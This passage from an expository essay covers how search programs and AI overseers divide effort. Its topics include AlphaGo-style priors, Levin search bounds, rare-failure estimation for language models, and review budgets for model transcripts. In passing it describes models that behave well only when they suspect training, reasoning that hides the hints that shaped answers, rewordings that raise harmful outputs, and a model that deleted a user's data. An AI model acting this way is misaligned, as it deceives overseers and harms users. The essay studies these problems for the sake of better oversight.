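A particular move therefore has about a 1 in 50 chance of such a boost. With the boost, a move that starts 0.4 behind would need about 220 simulations for its first try instead of 660,000, by the figures in the table. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, so the noise could decide whether the search tried the move at all. One search would probably still miss it, but there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 200 searches of similar positions gave it the boost. If the move then did well, training could raise its prior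 permanently.

Leela uses no noise in real games, which makes sense if the purpose of the noise is to improve later versions of the program. In training, the program can still learn from an unlikely move that turns out badly, but in a real game such a move only uses up time. Without the noise, though, the program loses this protection against priors that are still wrong when training ends.

*Impartial Games* (2022) describes how such errors can harm search in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. If the policy doesn't give the best moves a high prior, the search concentrates on worse ones and becomes much less effective. The paper calls noise indispensable for keeping the search from focusing too much on moves whose high priors may be wrong.

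*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* objects that random noise mostly promotes bad moves, since most moves are bad, and that programs usually add it only at the current position. Noise added there would not have raised the prior of Lee's wedge at move 78, because while AlphaGo was choosing move 77, the wedge was a possible reply one level down the tree. The paper proposes exploring a little at every level instead.

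A program can also keep its search broad through the targets it learns from. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a policy trained on visit shares keeps some probability on every move that looked reasonable in the search, and concentrates on one move only when the search strongly favored it. A policy trained to copy a single best move per position would lose this breadth. It might choose well most of the time and still give a later search very few other moves to explore.

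Leela also has an optional setting called temperature, which evens out or sharpens the priors before the search uses them. A temperature of 2 would make them proportional to the square roots of the original probabilities. That is the square-root rule for a searcher who can't remember past checks, so an engineer can switch allocation rules by changing the temperature, without retraining the policy.

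### A guarantee based on path probability

AlphaGo's rule works very well in practice, but it gives no useful limit on how long a search might take. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) notes that the original theory behind such searches guaranteed correct values after unlimited exploration, and that even this guarantee may fail when a learned estimate replaces the actual result of a game. A different method gives a firm limit on search time for single-player puzzles without chance events.

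Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin search, which runs candidate programs at speeds proportional to their probabilities, to problems that unfold as a sequence of steps. The policy gives each step a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole path. For each path it could extend, the method divides the number of steps by the path's probability, and it always extends the path with the lowest result. If a solution has $d$ steps and probability $\pi$, the number of positions the search expands before finding a solution is at most

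$$\frac{d}{\pi}$$

To prove the bound, let $C$ be the ratio $d/\pi$ for the solution. When the search reaches the solution, every path it has explored has a length of at most $C$ times its probability. The probabilities of the separate paths add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most $C$.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the policy gives each correct step a probability of 0.9. The path's probability is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, so the search expands at most about 165 positions. If the policy instead gives one of those steps a probability of 0.0001 and the other 19 stay at 0.9, the bound rises to about 1.5 million. (Orseau and Lelis also count the starting position, which adds about 5% to both figures.)

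A search needs to consider the number of steps in a path as well as its probability. Orseau and colleagues show that a search which always extends the most probable path may never find a solution, even one with a probability of 1/4. Suppose the first step is a choice between two equally probable branches. One is an endless corridor in which every later step is certain, so every path along it keeps a probability of 1/2. The other keeps splitting in two, so its paths quickly become less probable. The search follows the corridor forever. The Levin rule divides the number of steps by the probability and favors paths with a low result. This result grows with every step along the corridor, so the search eventually turns to the other branch.

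Orseau and Lelis also prove that for any search method, there are trees on which it needs nearly as many expansions as the bound allows. A search guided by a mistaken probability can therefore incur almost the full penalty unless it has another source of information, such as a good estimate of the remaining distance to a solution. In a tree where every step is a choice between two equally probable branches, the bound for a solution 20 steps down is about 22 million positions. With perfect guidance about which branches don't lead to a solution, the search would expand only 21.

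If the policy gives a correct step a probability of zero, the bound becomes infinite. Mixing in a little uniform probability prevents this. Suppose the searcher has ten options at each step and spreads 1% of the probability evenly across them, so that every step has a probability of at least 0.001. The bound for the path with the absurd step falls from 1.5 million to about 160,000, while the bound for the path the policy rates as likely rises only from 165 to 197.

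Another option is repeated sampling, in which the searcher samples actions from the policy for a fixed number of steps and starts again if it finds no solution. This works well when many paths lead to a solution, because their probabilities add up. If 1,000 different 20-step solutions each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, sampling should find one within about 2,000 expansions on average, while the Levin bound for any one of them is 2 million. But sampling can repeat paths that have already failed, so it does worse when there is only one solution, and it never finds a solution that takes more than the fixed number of steps.

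Training can also waste the information in failed searches. Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, explain that these policies usually learn only from problems that the search has solved within its budget, so a policy that starts out bad at hard problems gets little training on them. Tuero and colleagues also use the failed searches, picking out positions that the search reached and training the policy to travel between them. In their tests, the policy became effective after far fewer expansions.

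### How language models divide their computation

A language model also has a policy, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so an early choice can determine which line of thought gets most of the computation.

Language models don't generally keep a tree of alternatives with a count of visits to each. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried an AlphaGo-style search while developing its reasoning model R1 and reported in January 2025 that it had not worked well at scale. Text allows far more continuations than chess does, so the developers limited how far the search could branch, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. They also found it hard to train a reliable value network for partly finished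 reasoning.

A simpler way to explore is to run a model many times on the same question, but this can miss an improbable line of thought in three ways. If the line comes up once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts will include it only about 6% of the time. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which chooses only among the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 95%. And if the system finally takes a majority vote, it will discard a correct warning that appears in only one of the 64 answers. These methods are reasonable for finding the most probable answer but poor for finding a rare danger.

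The token probabilities can be misleading, though, because they apply to specific wordings. A model could mention a gas leak in hundreds of ways and at many points in its reasoning, so it may be much more likely to consider a leak somewhere than to produce any one phrase. It can also return to an idea it passed over earlier. Asking it directly for dangerous causes also changes the probabilities, much as a checklist would help the tenant.

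The best way to use computation also depends on the question. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind gave a model a fixed amount of computation for each mathematics problem and chose how to use it based on the problem's difficulty. This matched the results of a standard method, which generates many answers and picks the best, with about a quarter of the computation. But choosing how to use computation also takes computation, and they did not count the large number of trial answers they needed to estimate each problem's difficulty.

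AI agents that can delegate work to copies of themselves also have to choose how much computation to use. Anthropic said in a June 2025 description of its research system that agents had trouble judging how much effort a task deserved, so its engineers wrote rules into the agents' instructions. A simple factual question should get one agent and three to ten uses of tools such as web search, while complex research might get more than ten agents. These rules depend on how complicated the question is, but the answer to a simple question can still matter a great deal, as with the tenant's question about the boiler.

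Mathematical difficulty and complexity are fairly good guides to whether more thought will improve an answer, but they don't account for the stakes. A model that learns from ordinary right and wrong answers might stop thinking when further steps rarely change the answer. That would be efficient on its training problems but could be wrong for a rare disaster, where the value of computation comes almost entirely from a few unlikely cases. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of these three projects tested it by changing the stakes while keeping the question the same.

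### Medical diagnosis as a test

Doctors routinely consider diseases that a patient probably doesn't have. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a benchmark from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A model or doctor started with a short description and had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Microsoft's best-known configuration, built around OpenAI's o3 model, was right in about 80% of cases. Practising doctors, who worked without colleagues, books or search engines, averaged about 20%.

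The system used the same language model in several roles. One role kept a list of the three most probable diagnoses and updated their probabilities after each finding. Another looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposed tests that might refute it. Because the list includes only the top three, a deadly disease ranked fourth could drop out. The second role can bring it back even if its estimated probability is still low, which is roughly what supposing for the sake of argument does for the tenant.

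The result is good evidence that models can reach unusual diagnoses, but weaker evidence that they notice dangerous possibilities in ordinary practice, because journals tend to publish unusual cases. A model that has learned this can give rare diseases more weight on the test than they would deserve in a clinic. It is harder to spot the one patient with carbon monoxide poisoning in a run of patients with ordinary headaches.

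If one of 1,000 patients with headaches had been poisoned, a model that never included poisoning among the possible diagnoses could still be right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy would barely reflect the failure. A better evaluation would check for questions about whether other people in the home also had headaches and whether the headaches went away elsewhere. It would also count unnecessary tests, because a model that ordered a blood test for every patient would find the poisoned one but also test 999 people who didn't need it.

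### Stated probabilities and effort

A model may or may not have examined a probability it states, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. The length of the model's reasoning helps somewhat, but a long text may go over the same likely causes repeatedly.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't fully reliable either. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models questions with hints about the answer and checked how often their written reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models may differ. But if a model can use a consideration without writing it down, the possibility of carbon monoxide may still have influenced a model whose reasoning never mentions it.

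The stakes test is a more direct check. A researcher could give a model the tenant's evidence many times, sometimes adding that a friend with a weak heart has moved in, and ask for the probability of a leak. On average, the added detail should change how much the model reasons about the boiler but not the probability it gives. If the amount of reasoning also stayed the same, the model would be ignoring the stakes. The studies of reasoning and diagnosis described here did not make this comparison, so they don't show whether a model states a low probability after thinking carefully or instead of doing so.

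## Estimating the chance of AI failures too rare to sample

Suppose a company is about to release a medical chatbot that very occasionally tells someone with carbon monoxide poisoning to go back to bed. To find out how often this happens, the company could test the chatbot many times and count the failures. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials produce no failures is $(1-p)^n$. After a test with no failures, the company can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is given by

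$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A chatbot that fails once in 10 million uses has a 74% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. Once deployed, it would fail about 100 times in every billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

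The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the company recognizes every failure. If its checkers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If they can't recognize the failure at all, a test with no observed failures gives no bound, just as searchers learned nothing when they didn't hear Air France 447's beacons if the beacons were dead.

### Defining the problem

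Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define low-probability estimation as the problem of efficiently estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is a precisely specified distribution of inputs, $M(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, and $C$ is a test that gives 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. Ordinary sampling with $n$ samples works if the probability of failure is well above $1/n$. If the probability is far below $1/n$, the estimate is nearly always zero, whether the true figure is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 quintillion.

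A failure that never came up in training can still matter, because people may use the model far more often than its developers ran it. Some inputs may also be much more common in use than in testing, especially if someone is trying to make the model fail. Wu and Hilton's hardest case is a model that behaves well only when clues suggest it is in training. They suggest writing a distribution broad enough to give every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe under it.

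Wu and Hilton experimented only on language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. As a stand-in for a failure, they used cases where the model's most likely next token was one particular target token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. If a target has a probability of 1 in 10 million, that many ordinary samples have less than a 1% chance of producing it even once.

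### Searching for inputs that cause the failure

Two of the methods apply importance sampling, which also appeared in the account of how people imagine disasters, to the model's inputs.

Suppose an input has ten words, each chosen at random from a list of 100, and the model fails only if the first three are particular words in a particular order. The failure rate is 1 in a million. If a tester instead puts each of those three words in its place half the time, one input in eight causes the failure. Each such input is now 125,000 times as common as it would be under random selection, so it counts as 1/125,000 of a failure. The estimate is 1/8 × 1/125,000, or 1 in a million, and 80 inputs are enough to see about ten failures.

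The tester first has to find out which tokens to favor. Wu and Hilton's first method calculates how much each possible token in each position would raise the model's score for the target, and draws the helpful tokens more often. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss a failure that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. The second method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score.

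Both methods estimate the probability of a failure as zero if they find no input that causes it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) call this zero-estimate collapse and report that it was common for the rarest targets. An estimate of zero may therefore mean only that the search was too weak, even though it looks reassuring.

A failure's probability can be easy to estimate even when no known search could feasibly find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 binary digits. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible with known methods, but treating the codes as random gives an estimated probability of $1/2^{256}$. The same reasoning gives each value of a remote digit of π a credence of 1/10.

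### Recombining what happens inside the model

Wu and Hilton's other methods try to avoid the search by using the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing an input. The main one records the activations just before the model chooses a token, for about 65,000 inputs. It splits each set of activations into one part that measures how far they point in a direction that favors the target, and another that contains everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the fraction of these sets that would produce the target.

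Suppose a failure happens only when both parts are unusually extreme, each to a degree seen in 1 input in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the failure rate is 1 in 100 million. Among 65,000 inputs, about 6.5 will be extreme in the first part and about 6.5 in the second, but almost certainly none in both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 failures in 4.3 billion combinations, which is the correct rate. But the estimate will be too low if the extremes occur together more often than independence implies, and too high if they do so less often. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, it improved for a while but stayed worse than importance sampling, which they attribute to the assumption of independence.

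They scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. On the four-layer model, giving the same well-chosen number for every target scored 2.62 on average. Recombining activations scored 2.16, the first importance-sampling method 1.92 and the random walk 1.48. Even the random walk was rough, since a single estimate would score 1.48 if it were about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. But it was still much more informative than ordinary sampling with the same number of runs.

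### Breaking a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu's method also works on activations but doesn't pair them up. It uses multilevel splitting, which replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of fairly likely ones. To measure how close each set of activations is to producing the target token, it subtracts the highest score of any other token from the target's score. The model outputs the target when this margin is above zero.

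The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and chooses a threshold that about 40% of them reach. It drops the others and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold. It repeats this with higher and higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. For a target with a probability of 1 in a billion, this takes about 23 rounds, because $0.4^{23}$ is a little under 1 in a billion.

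The random steps require an assumption about how often extreme activations occur. Parulekar and Liu tested several assumptions on 12 targets in the hexadecimal text, which was the hardest case. With a bell curve, which makes extremes very rare, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With the distribution they normally use, which allows more extremes, only one was that far off, and with a distribution that allows even more, none were. The method's estimate can therefore be tiny mainly because someone assumed that extremes were rare. The method may also reach activations that no real input would produce.

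### Scoring an estimate of zero

Wu and Hilton's score divides by the estimate, so it is undefined when the estimate is zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, which could turn a zero into a small positive number. But they fitted the formula using the true probabilities, which, as Parulekar and Liu point out, nobody would know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu propose a score that needs no such adjustment. In its basic form, it is

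$$p^{\,\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when a probability is zero. The first factor makes a tenfold error count about the same whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The user chooses $\alpha$ to set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the penalties are as follows.

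| $\alpha$ | Penalty for an estimate ten times too high | Penalty for an estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

The middle row matches Wu and Hilton's score. In Parulekar and Liu's comparison with $\alpha = 1.5$, the penalty for missing a failure is much larger when the failure is relatively common. An estimate of zero receives a penalty of about 30 if the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 if it is 1 in 100,000.

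Which method looked best depended on the score. These are the averages for the four-layer model. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Wu and Hilton's score, after adjustment | Parulekar and Liu's score, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Parulekar and Liu's score, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling by random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling by position | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
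| Recombining activations | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | – | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling went from best to worst, probably in large part because the new score heavily penalizes its estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the code for recombining activations, which improved that method's results. Splitting did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, although the two were nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted more, recombination did better because its estimates tend to be too high.

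The true probability gets the best score for every value of $\alpha$, so a method that computes it could not score better by reporting a higher one. A user can therefore take the stakes into account when choosing a method, while still requiring each method to estimate the true probability.

Recombination is also much faster. On the two-layer model it took 1.3 seconds per target, compared with 408 seconds for splitting. At those speeds, checking 1,000 possible failures would take about 22 minutes with recombination and nearly five days with splitting.

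The differences between the methods are less certain for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" probability estimated from those runs could easily be off by half. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least reliable targets, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination under the equal penalties.

### Forecasting from a small test

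Jones and colleagues use the queries in a test to forecast how a model will behave on many more queries of the same kind. For each query they estimate an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer will show a particular bad behavior. This probability can be small but measurable even if the model has never given the bad answer.

They found that the highest elicitation probability grows in a fairly regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries gets the bad answer 1 time in $10^8$, and the most dangerous of 1,000 gets it 1 time in $10^4$. If the exponent, which fell from 8 to 4, keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 should get the bad answer 1 time in 100, and the most dangerous of 100,000 1 time in 10. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen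 nothing wrong. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, on a scale where this pattern is straight, and extends it.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because one set of 90,000 queries may happen to include a much more dangerous query than another.

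The forecasts can also guide how to allocate computation. In one experiment, a tester looking for dangerous queries could use a model that needs more computation per query to write a few, or one that needs less to write many. Choosing by the forecasts gave the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When one option was more than 100 times better, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

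These forecasts, like Choi's curve for the nuclear risks that analysts had discarded, depend on a pattern continuing beyond the data. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but real use could involve millions of times as many. The researchers drew the test and the later queries from the same source, whereas attackers change their methods when a query fails.

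Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. It again uses importance sampling, but over answers, sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often and reweighting the results to fit the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, so 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

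Their tests show that checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 313 harmful requests once each, always choosing the most probable next token, and gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to about 1 in 700. The lower figure may be too low, because importance sampling can miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely writes, and no practical number of ordinary samples could confirm the estimate. Still, a developer who had tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated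 the risk from people who phrased the same request differently.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used techniques from statistical physics to study unusual completions of children's stories, such as ones that are very hard to read. Their model had only about 8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they say that applying such methods to commercial models will take wide collaboration.

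### Estimating without samples

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to estimate such probabilities without running any inputs through the network. Coin tosses show how this is possible. The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A bell curve with these values puts the chance of at least 80 heads at about 1 in a billion, while the true chance is about 1 in 1.8 billion. The bell curve estimate requires no tosses, and more information about the shape of the distribution would improve it.

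Wilson Wu (not Gabriel Wu, Hilton's co-author), Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do something similar for a simple kind of neural network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start with a description of the inputs and calculate, for each layer in turn, the activations' averages, how the activations vary together, and how far their distribution is from a bell curve. After the last layer, they can estimate the network's average output. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, that average is the failure rate.

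They tested this on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. Ordinary sampling could run 5,695 inputs with about as much computation as the new method used. Once the failure rate falls below 1 in 5,695, sampling has a larger typical error than guessing zero. The new method's typical error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

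These networks had random weights and bell-curve inputs, and the method has no good guarantees for trained networks. This is a severe limitation because training gives a network its useful and dangerous behavior. Wu and colleagues conjecture that calculation can match any method of estimation, including sampling, if one also knows how training or some other process selected the network's weights. They reason that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. If they are right, researchers could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having the programs play. They call the conjecture bold, and a result for random networks is only a small step towards it.

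Success would also give developers a new way to train models. A rare disaster may never occur when a model is trained on random examples, so the model may never learn to avoid it. If developers could calculate the probability of the disaster from the model's weights, they could train the model to reduce that probability even if the disaster had never occurred. Wu and colleagues have trained a small network using calculated estimates, although this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training and didn't involve a rare disaster.

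### Failures that someone has to define

All of these methods need a test for what counts as a failure. The test is trivial when the failure is a single token, but Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one token could block it. The more serious failures are likely to involve long answers or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could judge these, for example by checking whether code contains a bug. Angell and colleagues already use models as judges and warn that these judges make mistakes.

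When a failure is very rare, even an accurate judge can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones. In a million answers it will flag about 11, only one of them harmful, so the estimated rate will be about 11 times too high. A judge that doesn't recognize a certain kind of harm will make the estimate too low, and better sampling won't correct that.

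No test exists for a failure that nobody has thought of. The company with the medical chatbot might have a good estimate of how often the chatbot overlooks carbon monoxide and still have no estimate of how often it recommends a dangerous combination of medicines.

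## Dividing an oversight budget

A company can find failures it never thought to test for by reading records of what its model did in real use. It can't pay people to read every record, so it has to choose which ones. One obvious way is to estimate how likely each record is to contain a problem and have reviewers start with the most likely ones, so the estimates determine which records get read.

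Suppose a company collects 1,000,000 transcripts a month, each the full record of one session with an AI model, and has enough staff to review 10,000 of them. In most sessions the model only chats with a user. In some it writes and runs code, and in a few it can make payments.

| Kind of session | Transcripts | Estimated chance of a problem in each | Expected problems | Reviews, ranking by risk | Expected catches |
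|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 900,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding | 99,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| Payments | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | – | 20.8 | 10,000 | 10.9 |

If all problems are equally harmful, all transcripts take equally long to read, and reviewers recognize every problem they see, the company catches the most problems by reading every payment session and using the rest of its budget on coding sessions. This should catch 10.9 problems, or 52% of the total, from 1% of the transcripts. Reading 10,000 random transcripts would catch about 0.2.

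This is the householder's rule of checking in order of probability. The square-root rule would spread the reviews more evenly, but the company doesn't need it because it can keep a list of what it has read. Under this ranking, the company would review no chats until its budget passed 100,000 reviews, ten times its present size.

If the estimates are right, it is sensible to ignore the chats, because reviewing a chat is worth only a hundredth as much as reviewing a coding session. But if a problem in a chat did more than 100 times as much harm as one in a coding session, the company should move all 9,000 coding reviews to chats. Telling someone with carbon monoxide poisoning to go back to bed might well be more than 100 times as harmful as putting a bug in a spreadsheet.

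The estimates may also be wrong. The company knows fairly well how often payment sessions go wrong, because it reads all of them, but its figure of 1 in a million for chats could be a default that nobody has examined.

### A minimum of random checks

Suppose the company moves 1,000 reviews from coding sessions to chats picked at random. It loses 0.1 expected catches in the coding sessions and gains 0.001 in the chats, but it also tests its estimate of how often chats contain problems. If 1 chat in 100 contains a problem, the chance that all 1,000 checks come up clean is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 37%.

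| Random checks of chats | Expected catches given up | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 100 | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | Almost zero | 5% | 74% |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | Almost zero | 0.01% | 41% |

Random checks are good at catching extreme errors in an estimate but can easily miss errors that are merely large. If 1 in 10,000 chats had a problem, there would be 90 problems a month, more than four times what the company expects from all its transcripts together, yet even 9,000 checks could easily find none of them. If 1,000 checks find no problems, the company still can't rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% level, which would mean 2,700 problems a month.

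Whether the checks are worth 0.1 catches depends on what lies behind the 1 in a million, as with the landlord's two boilers. Suppose half of it comes from isolated slips. The other half comes from a 1 in 2,000 chance that the model has an unknown fault, which would spoil 1 chat in 1,000. If the fault exists, it causes 900 problems a month, and 1,000 random checks have a 63% chance of turning up at least one. If the company can then repair the fault before the next month, the checks prevent on average

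$$\frac{1}{2{,}000} \times 0.63 \times 900 \approx 0.28$$

problems in that month alone, nearly three times what they cost. If the whole 1 in a million came from isolated slips, the checks would be worth almost nothing, because they could hardly change what the company does.

With these figures, if the checks find at least one problem, the credence in a fault should rise from 1 in 2,000 to 39%. The expected rate for chats then rises to about 1 in 2,600, above the 1 in 10,000 for coding sessions, so chats should rank ahead of coding the next month.

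The checks have to be random for this to work, because a reviewer who picked the 1,000 most suspicious-looking chats would be relying on the same sort of judgment that gave the chats their low score.

### Scores that nobody corrects

Without random checks, a low score can last indefinitely. The company uses what it learns from each month's reviews to score the next month's transcripts, then uses those scores to decide what to review. Since it never reviews chats, it learns nothing about them, and their score doesn't change. Meanwhile, the reviewers find about ten problems a month in the payment sessions, which makes the ranking look successful.

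This is the same loop as the tenant's, but in an organization. Random checks can break it, as random noise does in Leela Chess Zero's training games. With 1,000 random checks a month, a problem that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of going unnoticed in the first month, but only a 5% chance of going unnoticed for three months.

Bad record-keeping can make the loop worse. Suppose the company's database marks every transcript as clean unless a reviewer has reported a problem in it. After a year it contains 10.8 million "clean" chats, and an analyst who treated them all as reviewed would put the highest plausible rate at about 1 in 3.6 million. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, those chats would contain 10,800 problems. The database should leave the label blank for transcripts nobody has read.

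The company also has to weight the problems it finds, as importance sampling does with its samples. Reviewers read every payment session but only 1,000 of the 900,000 chats, chosen at random, so a payment problem counts once and a chat problem represents about 900. A monthly report that listed ten payment problems and one chat problem without weighting them would make the chats look like the smaller worry.

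### Reading effort in breast screening

In the Swedish screening program, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomized trial that compared this practice with a system in which AI risk scores help decide how many radiologists read each one.

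The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, an AI program sent some examinations to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

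| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the new system was not much worse, which they defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, and the 95% confidence interval, from 35% lower to 18% higher, was within that limit. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and the researchers said it "was not powered to show superiority" (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The higher detection rate is better supported, although it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

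*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis of the same trial found 44% less reading in the AI group. If reading time depends only on the number of readings, about 88% of the examinations had one reader instead of two.

The trial is good evidence that one can spend much less effort on low-risk cases without doing much harm. But a radiologist still read every examination, so the trial doesn't support going as far as the company that never opens a chat. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the examinations from the benefit of the AI's help in reading them.

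The screening program has another advantage over the company because missed cancers are eventually discovered. A woman whose cancer the radiologists overlooked will usually develop symptoms, and her diagnosis then counts against the system that missed it. The company may never learn of a problem it overlooked in a transcript.

Users' reactions provide some of this missing information. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and then to check whether ChatGPT might have caused it. These conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and the model supplied code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became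 apparent only when the annoyed user reported losing all their data.

A factor of two is small compared with the factor of 10,000 that separates payment sessions from chats in the invented example. The method is attractive because nobody has to list the problems in advance. The judges also rate each problem's severity from 0 to 7, so a company could rank by stakes as well as by probability. Sheahan found that more capable judges gave ratings closer to those of human experts.

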